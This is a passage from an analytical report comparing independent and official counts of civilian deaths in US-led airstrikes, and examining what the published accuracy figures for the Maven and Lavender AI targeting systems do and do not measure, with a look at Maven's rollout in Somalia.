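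Investigators found that 75 civilians had died. In central Qaiyara alone, 13 of 40 airstrikes had killed 43 people. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force, which had also bombed it, had acknowledged none.

Because either air force might have carried out a given strike, Khan and Gopal asked the coalition to check their coordinates against its strike log. Coalition analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log listed a strike within 50 metres. Khan and Gopal also tried a looser limit of 600 metres.

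| Sites counted | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 m of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
| Within 600 m of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| All sites, coalition or Iraqi | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

The rate is roughly one in five whichever row is used. The coalition's data showed civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was about 31 times the official rate.

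There was reason to use the looser limit, because the coalition's strike log had errors, although an Air Force captain who assessed allegations had told Khan and Gopal that the military could account for every weapon. In the log, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but a video the coalition had uploaded showed a direct hit on the plant. The log also had no strike on the town's main bridge, but another video showed one. An officer explained that the coalition had made several strikes within an hour and logged only one.

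About a third of the deadly strikes seemed to have had an ISIS target nearby. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target. An informant in Qaiyara told them he had seen an ISIS mortar under some trees near the rail yard and passed on the coordinates. ISIS had moved the mortar before the coalition acted. The bombs killed a father, a mother and three of their four children, though nothing suggests that the weapons missed.

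### The Pentagon's assessment files

Khan later sued for the military's assessments, and in 2021 The New York Times published the 1,311 she had obtained, out of at least 2,866 reports on airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible, about one in six. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) found that investigators had visited the site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

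The military had closed about a quarter of the non-credible cases because they lacked details such as a precise place or date. It had rejected more than half because the logs showed no matching strike, or too many possible ones. Some of these rejections were surely right, since Iraqi, Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing too. Others came from poor map work. Reviewers dropped a report of about 30 deaths in Siha, a district of Mosul, because they couldn't find the district. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths* recounts that the reporters quickly found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah".

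The military first reported several of the strikes in these files as successes. In April 2016 it announced that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for ISIS, in a house in Mosul. The strike had killed four civilians but not Prakash, whom Turkish border guards arrested months later. In July 2016 special operations forces reported killing 85 ISIS fighters at three "staging areas" near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. Khan went there in 2018 and found that the bombs had hit houses where about 200 villagers sheltered from the fighting each night. She concluded that more than 120 had died. The military's investigation conceded that the strike had killed between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed" with the fighters, so its record still describes most of the dead as ISIS fighters.

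Reviewers could correct a strike team's errors using the same kind of evidence. After a strike on a supposed explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria, analysts re-examined the stored video and rejected nearly everything the strike team had believed. They found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent secondary explosions, which would have suggested stored explosives, were reflections from a nearby building, and one of the people running away was a child. The factory was probably a cotton gin. The analysts found these errors only after reports of deaths had appeared online.

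Khan's team also visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted, and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. The causes they found differed from those in the files. The figures overlap because one strike can have several causes.

| Cause | Military's files | Sites Khan's team visited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
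| Failing to notice civilians | a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | nearly a third of casualties | half of casualties |
| Someone entering the area after launch | over half of cases, 10% of casualties | no figure given |

The files contain the least information about misidentification, the error that matters most for a system that recommends targets. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who worked on the Joint Staff's 2018 review, had predicted this. He and a colleague wrote in a dissenting footnote that, with few troops on the ground, the military should expect to undercount its misidentifications. Video shows a man walking into the frame after launch, but it doesn't show that the men already there were farmers, and the people reviewing it have often already decided that they were not.

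The sites were not a random sample, so the percentages in the right-hand column may differ noticeably from those for the air war as a whole. The comparison of death tolls within single incidents is more reliable. Where the military accepted a case because journalists or charities had already investigated on the ground, its toll roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases, Khan's team found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had.

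The military drew few lessons from these deaths. Only a quarter of the credible files contain a further review, a recommendation or a lesson learned. The forms have no boxes for the causes of a fatal error, so the causes were hard to tally. Lewis, who tried to analyse the assessments together for the 2018 review, said officials cut almost all of his findings.

### Raqqa

The largest gap between independent and coalition counts of civilian deaths in a single battle comes from Raqqa, the ISIS capital in Syria, which the coalition and its Syrian allies besieged from June to October 2017. Airwars' *At least 1,600 civilians died in US-led Coalition actions at Raqqa* (2019) reports the result of a joint study with Amnesty International. The coalition had admitted 159 deaths by then.

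For the study, Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city over four visits, went to more than 200 strike locations and interviewed over 400 witnesses and survivors. The study also drew on 429 reports of civilian harm that Airwars had collected from local media and social networks during the battle. More than 3,000 volunteers examined satellite images to establish when each of 11,000 buildings was destroyed.

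The study's total of 1,600 civilian deaths combines evidence of differing certainty. Amnesty verified 641 names on the ground. The two groups had more than 1,000 names in all, and the rest of the total comes from reports they judged credible. The 641 verified names are four times the coalition's figure, and the full total is ten times. The safest single comparison is "at least four times".

The coalition replied that it took every allegation seriously and that Amnesty had sent it 86 new ones. It had already either accepted 43 of these or found no matching strike, and it asked for more information on the other 43. Britain's air force took part in the campaign, and the British defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, had dismissed earlier Amnesty findings as "disgraceful". The coalition's tally of civilian deaths later rose to about 180.

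American officials had called the war the most precise air campaign in history, but much of the bombardment of Raqqa was artillery fire. Amnesty International's *Syria* quotes an American official boasting of 30,000 artillery rounds, and gives the margin of error of unguided shells as more than 100 metres. Even if the officials' claim was true of the air strikes, it did not cover the shelling.

The Pentagon then asked RAND to review the battle. According to *Civilian Casualties*, a summary of the review, RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and read thousands of pages of assessments and strike logs. They accused nobody of breaking the law of war and found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which are stricter than the law. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians*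 (2022) reported that RAND blamed most deaths on conditions in the city and poor intelligence.

RAND found that the forces at Raqqa mostly followed the rules and still killed hundreds of civilians, by the military's own count as well as by others. This is worrying because it suggests that enforcing the existing rules would not be enough to prevent such deaths. McNerney, who led the RAND work, called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison", according to Tritten (2022), *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*. Later in 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan for reducing civilian harm, though the Trump administration has since tried to close the centre set up to support such work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

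### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile into a courtyard in Kabul. Three days earlier, a bombing at the city's airport had killed at least 182 people, including 13 American troops, and commanders expected another. Officials said the strike had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives. According to The Express Tribune's *Study faults US military on civilian casualties*, the Pentagon initially assessed that it had killed militants preparing to attack American forces. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

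The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. A drone had followed his car that day, and remote analysts mistook what he loaded into it for bomb parts. Ahmadi's colleagues told reporters from The New York Times that he used to fill water canisters at the office to take home. When the reporters asked for pictures of the canisters, they learned that the office had security cameras. The footage showed Ahmadi collecting water for his family and a laptop for his boss.

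The drone video and the security video showed the same man doing the same things, a few hours apart at most, but from different angles and to viewers with different questions in mind. The Pentagon withdrew its account within three weeks. It then maintained that Ahmadi had parked beside an ISIS safe house, but the reporters showed that the house was a family home.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 reported that he had found no violation of the law. He attributed the deaths to errors in execution, communication failures, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes). He found that a child was visible in the drone video about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer would have had to be looking for one. He recommended, among other things, that strike teams include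 people whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions.

Confirmation bias explains the strike better than officials' later statements about it. Khan later obtained a redacted 66-page investigation by Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region. According to Common Dreams, it showed that military officials had known the strike had probably killed civilians, including children, and had lied about it.

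The Kabul claim was quickly discredited because there were reporters in the city and the dead man's employer had cameras. Investigators rarely have either advantage. That autumn, Khan visited 15 households in the hamlet of Barang in southern Afghanistan. They had lost an average of five civilian members each, mostly to airstrikes. She had to check the deaths against gravestones because the families had never had death certificates.

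### How much the military's replies explain

The military's most reasonable reply is that investigators often cannot reach the site of a strike. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told Khan that in hostile territory they might be unable to visit or interview anyone. This was plainly true of Mosul in 2015. It is a good reason to base a first verdict on video, but a weaker one for not reviewing that verdict after ISIS had gone, when Khan, Gopal and Amnesty's researchers were able to visit. Coalition investigators themselves inspected a site in western Mosul twice after a strike there in March 2017 killed more than 100 people.

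Lack of access to strike sites probably explains much of the undercount in incidents that the military accepted, where Khan's team found up to twice the official toll. It explains less about the incidents that the military rejected, because reviewers dismissed most of them after comparing a report with the log. Better logs and map searches would have prevented some of those rejections without a site visit.

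Another reply is that the critics blame the coalition for deaths that others caused. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, its former commander, wrote in 2017 that critics often relied on scant information from "questionable sources". In Khan and Gopal's sample, wrong attribution could explain much of the death toll, which drops from 75 to 21 if only the 30 closest matches count. It could not explain the share of strikes that killed civilians, because six of those 30 did. The coalition had not acknowledged any of the 21 deaths either.

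Blame is harder to assign in Raqqa, because ISIS mines and snipers also killed people trying to flee. Amnesty and Airwars had already made some allowance for this, attributing to the coalition about half of the more than 3,000 civilian deaths that local sources alleged in the incidents they examined. Even if they were still wrong about who killed half of the 641 people whose deaths Amnesty verified on the ground, the remaining 320 would be twice the number the coalition had admitted.

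The objection about samples is stronger. Khan and Gopal picked three built-up areas, while the official rate of one in 157 covers all of Iraq, including strikes on targets with no houses nearby. This difference must explain some of the 31-fold gap. They argue that their sample, if anything, understates the rate, because it leaves out western Mosul, where the bombing was heaviest, and because the coalition had unusually good informants in the area they studied. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the strikes in open country that the official rate includes.

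If strikes in the three areas were ten times as likely to kill civilians as the average strike in Iraq, an assumption that seems generous to the coalition, the national rate would still be one in 50, three times the official figure. The 31-fold gap is probably the least reliable number in the study and shouldn't be quoted as a measure of the whole war. The official count of zero for the 103 sites is much harder to explain away.

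Relatives and neighbours have reasons to say that a dead man was not a fighter, and a reporter arriving months later may not be able to tell whether he was. But of the 43 people whom Khan and Gopal counted as killed in central Qaiyara, eight were women and 16 were children aged 14 or under. Even if all 19 men had belonged to ISIS, the two air forces together would still have missed at least 23 civilian deaths in about a square mile.

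## Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

In Iraq and Syria, journalists could establish whom the coalition had misidentified only months or years after the strikes. Developers can test software that picks out targets before anyone relies on it, so its error rate ought to be easier to find out. Public discussion, however, has centered on two figures, about 60% for the image recognition in Project Maven and 90% for Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The figures measure different things, and neither became public with the details a reader would need to compare them, so they don't show that Lavender is the better system.

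### How a model gets a score

Machine-learning software learns from examples. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US Military Academy, compares it to a small child who sees enough cars to start recognising brands and models. To teach it to recognise tanks, people draw a labelled box around every tank in a set of aerial photographs. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Developers train the model on most of the images, then run it on the rest and compare its boxes with the ones people drew.

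The model gives each detection a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.8, and the software hides any detection that scores below it. Every object in the test then falls into one of four groups: tanks the model marked, tanks it missed, other objects it marked as tanks, and other objects it did not mark.

Testers can calculate several percentages from these four counts. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model got right, including the tractors it correctly ignored. Recall is the share of the tanks present that the model marked. Positive predictive value is the share of the things marked as tanks that really are tanks. Engineers also call it "precision", adding another meaning to that word.

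### A 90% system that is usually wrong

In an invented territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters. A system catches 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Everyone else | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 116,000 | 884,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system finds 90% of the real targets. Its overall accuracy is also 90%, because it classifies 900,000 of the million people correctly. But only 18,000 of the 116,000 people it flags are fighters, a positive predictive value of about 15.5%. Overall accuracy is especially useless here, since a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

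The cause is the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system examines. If *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of real targets caught and *w* the share of everything else wrongly flagged, then

positive predictive value = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 2%, wrong flags far outnumber right ones because there are 49 civilians for every fighter. The same system has a positive predictive value of 90% when *p* is 50%. A developer who tests on equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks will therefore see 90% on every measure, and may quote that figure in good faith to an officer searching a province with hardly any tanks.

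Raising the threshold helps, at the price of missing more fighters. These three settings are also invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Fighters caught | Others wrongly flagged | People flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 12,980 | 92% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 25,800 | 62% |
| Loose | 90% | 10% | 116,000 | 16% |

Moving from the strict to the middle threshold adds 12,820 names, of which only 4,000 belong to fighters. That is fewer than one in three, although 62% of the names on the whole list are still correct. Lowering a threshold because the list has run short therefore adds names that are much less likely to be correct than those already on it.

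### Maven's 60%

The accuracy figures usually quoted for Maven became public in 2024. In tests, its software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, the software's rate dropped below 30%.

The task was to identify objects in images. An analyst who knows that an object is a tank still has to find out whose it is, whether its crew has abandoned it, and who lives nearby. The 60% score also applies only to Maven's recognition software as it was in or before 2024, not to everything now called Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes Maven's automatic target recognition from the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that displays its detections.

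"Correctly identified 60% of the time" most naturally means the share of real objects found. If so, the figure doesn't count false detections. Suppose the software finds 60 of the 100 tanks in an area. If it also marks 40 tractors as tanks, its positive predictive value is 60%. If it marks 540 tractors as tanks, the value is 10%. Both systems would have the same published score, but an officer would be right to treat them very differently.

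The importance of the gap between the software's 60% and the analyst's 84% depends on how people use the software. If the software's misses are independent of the analyst's, the two together miss only about 6% of tanks (0.40 × 0.16). If they tend to miss the same tanks, the software adds little. An analyst who looks only inside the boxes the software draws can find at most 60%.

Supporters of Maven argue that without the software, often nobody would look at the images at all. CSIS cites an estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. If analysts have time for a tenth of the footage and find 84% of the tanks in it, they find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that processes all the footage and finds 60% of the tanks finds about seven times as many. This is a strong case for using the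 software to decide where people should look, but it doesn't justify treating the software's detections as identifications.

Early users of Maven had worse problems than a low accuracy score. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first algorithms sent to Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately, so the labels flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. The special operators disconnected the software, according to Lawfare. A contractor then worked with the operators to adjust it, and it eventually marked a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

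Because of the flicker, a score depends heavily on what the tester counts. If frames were independent, software that recognises a truck in 60% of single frames would have a more than 99.9% chance of recognising it at least once in ten frames (1 − 0.4¹⁰). False alarms also add up. A rock with a 1% chance of being mistaken for a truck in each frame would have about a 95% chance of being mistaken for one at least once in ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Both figures are too high because real frames resemble one another, but a developer could still truthfully say that the same software finds 60% of trucks or nearly all of them.

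The software has almost certainly improved since. Manson said it was unreliable for years after Somalia and still not good enough in Ukraine, though American officials found the wider platform very helpful there. CSIS writes that the platform's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically and that it can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but gives no error rate to support either claim. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer accuracy figure, even though US forces have used Maven heavily in the war with Iran.

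### Twenty people doing the work of two thousand

The most striking public numbers about Maven concern speed and staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS quotes an assessment that found a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000. CSIS also repeats an anonymous official's claim that large language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could handle 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 after.

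There is no reason to doubt that these gains are large, since analysts previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. But none of the numbers measures whether analysts identified the targets correctly, and readers easily assume they do. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Georgetown work for the statement that the corps cut the time needed to "accurately target" by a factor of 100. In the version CSIS quotes, the factor of 100 compares 2,000 staff with 20 and does not involve accuracy. Even in a careful paper by specialists, a staffing comparison seems to have become a claim about time and accuracy.

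Nominating targets faster also produces more errors, even if accuracy stays the same. If 90% of nominated targets are correct, 1,000 nominations a day include 100 wrong ones, and 5,000 include 500. Reviewers must then find five times as many mistakes a day, with a fifth of the time for each target unless the army adds reviewers.

### Lavender's 90%

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call revealed Lavender in April 2024. Their report, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024), draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the Gaza war. They described a program that analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. The program uses known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as examples and looks for people who resemble them.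 Suspicious signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. It concluded that the tool he described, which it believes was Lavender or something built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, the training data contain some known positives and many people whose status is unknown. The method makes sense when the only confirmed cases are fighters. But without a set of confirmed civilians, developers can't directly measure how often the tool wrongly flags civilians, so they need a separate check of the results.

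According to +972, the Israeli army checked Lavender's accuracy about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system.

The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90% is a positive predictive value. It already reflects the base rate and should not be put through the calculation above. Taken at face value, it is far better than 15.5%. Four of +972's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate implies that about 3,700 were marked wrongly. If the sample was 300, the margin of sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

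The 90% figure is surprisingly high, though, for a program that works from phone records and chat groups. It implies that Lavender was right about 33,300 of the 37,000 people it marked. If Gaza's armed groups had 40,000 members (the Israeli military speaks of tens of thousands), Lavender would have found 83% of them while wrongly marking only 3,700 of the other 2.26 million residents, about one in 600. Even if it considered only adult men, perhaps 600,000 people, it would have been wrong about only one non-member in 150. This is possible, but it is easier to believe if the checkers used a loose standard for what counted as correct.

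### What counted as correct

Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, so its affiliates included police officers, clerks and rescue workers. Under both international law and the Israeli military's own rules, a person can be targeted for belonging to an organised armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities. "Affiliation with Hamas" is a broader category. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the affiliated people in the sample held civilian jobs. If, hypothetically, one in five did, the share of actual fighters would fall from 90% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and the number of people wrongly marked would be over 10,000.

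A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 that the examples of "Hamas operatives" used to train Lavender included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Training on these examples would have made the program flag more people in the general population who communicate as rescue workers do. If the people checking its accuracy used the same loose definition of "Hamas operative", they would have counted those flags as correct, so even an honest test could have missed the problem.

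The checkers probably also lacked ground truth. +972 describes the check as manual, which most likely means that analysts looked at intelligence files, since they could not check in person. Some of Lavender's errors came from phones that had once belonged to an operative, and in those cases the file might well have misled the analyst too. B., the senior officer who provides most of the report's detail, said the most common mistakes came from targets who had passed their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger.

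Even if the 90% figure was sound, it would have applied only to the threshold at which staff took the sample. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the 37,000 figure was a peak that changed with the definition of an operative. At broader settings, the program began to flag police and civil defence staff. As in the invented example, the names added by lowering the threshold were probably wrong more often than average, so the 90% figure was likely to be most inaccurate on the days when officers were under the most pressure to find targets.

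### The dispute over human review

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They say an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The IDF give no accuracy figure in the statement, but argue that their intelligence tools can never be the sole basis for choosing a target, however accurate they are.

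That would be a good argument if analysts did what the rules require. An analyst who investigated each name from scratch would catch most of Lavender's errors, and a high error rate would mainly waste the analyst's time. But +972's sources described only one check, that the target was a man, and B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. This check would catch a phone that had passed to its owner's wife but not one that had passed to his brother. Because it would not remove men who were wrongly marked, Lavender's error rate for men would have carried over to the target list.

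The 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work on junior targets, not an average for the army. Sources in a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, said that vetting recommendations from Lavender and another system took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the army had at first required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

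Kahn and colleagues, citing that investigation, call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect", which goes further than the investigation does. The investigation contradicts the idea that reviews were always that short, but it supports the claim that some were perfunctory. Two of its sources seem to confirm the most damaging parts of +972's account. The best reading of the evidence is that the quality of review varied a lot between units and weeks, and that some soldiers skipped it.

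The shortage of time to check targets seems to have come largely from the pace that commanders wanted. The Washington Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken each soldier around 123 hours, or about ten 12-hour shifts. The real workload would have been higher, because they also had buildings to check and not all of them would have been analysts.

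The war crimes researcher Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that the military and the officers may both be telling the truth, with the military describing how targeting is supposed to work and the officers describing what happened under pressure. He cites the speed of the campaign as evidence. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty to review them. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied under the article that law and procedure do not require a lawyer to see every file, and that unnamed sources should be treated with far more caution.

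Cox is right about the sources, and the arithmetic is weaker evidence than it looks. Thirty-six targets an hour split among ten lawyers gives each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but not absurd. Those 100 hours also came before the army is supposed to have approved Lavender's lists for sweeping use, so they can't show how people reviewed its output. The accounts in +972 also conflict on timing. The army reportedly approved automatic use about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and another source placed the widest use several weeks in. It is unknown how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked.

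There is stronger evidence that a scoring system existed than there is about how people used it. +972 obtained footage of a lecture in which a Unit 8200 officer said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". A database that only cross-references files would not need a threshold. Three people familiar with Israel's systems separately told the Post about the scores.

### Gospel

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, produces lists of buildings and other structures. The IDF says it combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to research. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military claims Gospel helps find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, and that critics call the system unproven at best.

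The published figures for Gospel all measure output. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day, which is 730 times the earlier rate. The military announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it strike 12,000 targets. No public figure shows how many of the buildings the system classified correctly.

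An accuracy figure for Gospel would also be hard to interpret. Human Rights Watch, relying on media reports, lists the targets as military sites, including tunnels; the family homes of suspected militants; and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population. Someone could in principle confirm that a tunnel exists by digging. A family home is a correct result only if the suspicion about the man is correct and he still lives there, so errors from the kind of scoring that Lavender does carry over. For a power target, the system can identify the right building even though that building is civilian.

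The most concrete evidence of error concerns the software that supplies such systems with data. An internal audit found that one of the military's language-processing tools was less accurate than a human officer. Some Arabic tools failed on slang, and one could not tell when "watermelon" was code for a bomb. Analysts could see the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not distinguish software's findings from people's, so a commander who knew about the audit would not have known which reports to doubt.

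One soldier also told the Washington Post about software for estimating how many civilians were at home before a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings. It worked out the number of people in a district from the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided that by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. If nobody had left, but half the residents were children without phones and half the adults' phones were dead because Israel had cut off the electricity, the result would be exactly 25%, and a full building would get a green light.

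*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the military's use of AI in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle the claims without access to the systems. The judgement fits the figures above, though it is partly inferred from which numbers the military chose to publish.

### What a test before use can establish

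A good test can measure how often a model finds a given kind of object, and how often it raises false alarms, on images like those in the test. It can also compare the model with human analysts on the same images and expose a bad model before anyone uses it. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021–22 Maven's developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

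Picking the best-scoring models from a large group can inflate their scores, however. If 1,500 models all really found 60% of tanks, and each was tested on its own random set of 100 pictures, the best would score around 75% by luck alone. The Maven algorithms did not all do the same job, so the effect there would have been smaller. Testing the chosen models again on pictures not used to choose them corrects for this inflation.

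Repeating a test doesn't help if conditions no longer resemble the training images. Maven's training images came disproportionately from deserts, where vehicles stand out against sand. In Ukraine, the algorithms had to process images of snow and of Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Someone who knows what a tank is can recognise a broken one, but the model had learned only what labelled tanks looked like from above. Developers can retrain the model on images of snow and wrecks, but they first have to know that it is failing, and missed detections are easy to overlook.

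The enemy also changes its methods on purpose. Israeli developers trained one algorithm to search satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. Whatever its test score, the algorithm would become nearly useless if Hamas bought different cloth. The developers could not have measured this in advance, because Hamas would be responding to the algorithm's success.

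War can make an indicator unreliable even if nobody tries to deceive the system. Before October 2023, frequent changes of phone or address may have been fairly good evidence that a person in Gaza was a militant. Suppose 30% of militants and 1% of other people did this, so the habit was 30 times as common among militants. Then bombing displaces most of the population, families share whatever phones still work, and the figures become 60% and 40%. The habit is now only 1.5 times as common among militants, and a program that still gave it the old weight would mark displaced families as suspects.

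The army's sample check of Lavender took place during the war, which makes it better than a peacetime test. But it came only about two weeks in, and the published accounts don't mention a repeat. The IEMed (2025), a Barcelona institute for Mediterranean studies, lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns people have raised about Israel's systems. If nobody took another sample, officers who relied on the 90% figure in December were relying on a measurement from October.

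## Strikes made with AI assistance in Somalia, Syria and Iran

The Israeli army's check on Lavender covered names on a list. To learn what happened to people attacked with the help of such software, outsiders have to link a particular strike to a particular program, and they seldom can. The best-documented cases are American, because monitors have logged the strikes and officials who worked on Project Maven have told journalists where the military deployed it.

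### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017 the Pentagon introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. By then the United States had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, with drones and raids for over a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare civilian harm in the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. The figures below come from the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

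| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, the later 153 would have killed about 60 people (153 × 25/64), which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, and this part of the rise is less certain. The proportions imply that about nine of the first 64 strikes harmed civilians, and a little over 30 of the later 153. Even if the risk per strike hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

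Figures like these are stronger evidence against reassuring claims about AI than for accusations that it caused harm. Airwars counted at least 79 civilian deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI came to Somalia without harm to civilians. The figures also cast doubt on the claim that AI made the strikes much safer. If Maven had halved the risk of a strike harming civilians, from one in seven to one in 14, about 11 of the 153 strikes should have harmed civilians. Airwars recorded nearly three times as many, so some other change would have had to cancel out the improvement.

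The same numbers don't show that Maven caused the deaths, because the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". For most of Barack Obama's presidency, US forces could attack suspected members of al-Shabaab only if officials judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive let commanders kill anyone they took to be a member, with less coordination beforehand between the military and the intelligence agencies. The administration also relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have led to more strikes, and deadlier ones, without software.

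The directive came about nine months before Maven and applied during more than a third of the "before" period, so the dates do not fully separate the two causes. Splitting that period at March 2017 would help. The directive is the likelier cause if harm per strike jumped in the spring, and Maven is if it jumped in the winter. With only 64 strikes to divide, the answer would be unreliable.

It is also unclear how many of the 153 strikes used the software. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the early version because they found it useless, so Maven may have contributed little at first. But a tool for finding more targets can raise the death toll without raising the error rate, and the largest increase was in the number of strikes. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm, and the data support little more than that.

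Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no checkable figures. The military's findings on who died in Somalia are not much more useful. In one case The Intercept (2019) described, officials cited "circumstantial factors" for deciding that the dead had links to al-Shabaab, without explaining what the factors were or what counted as a link.

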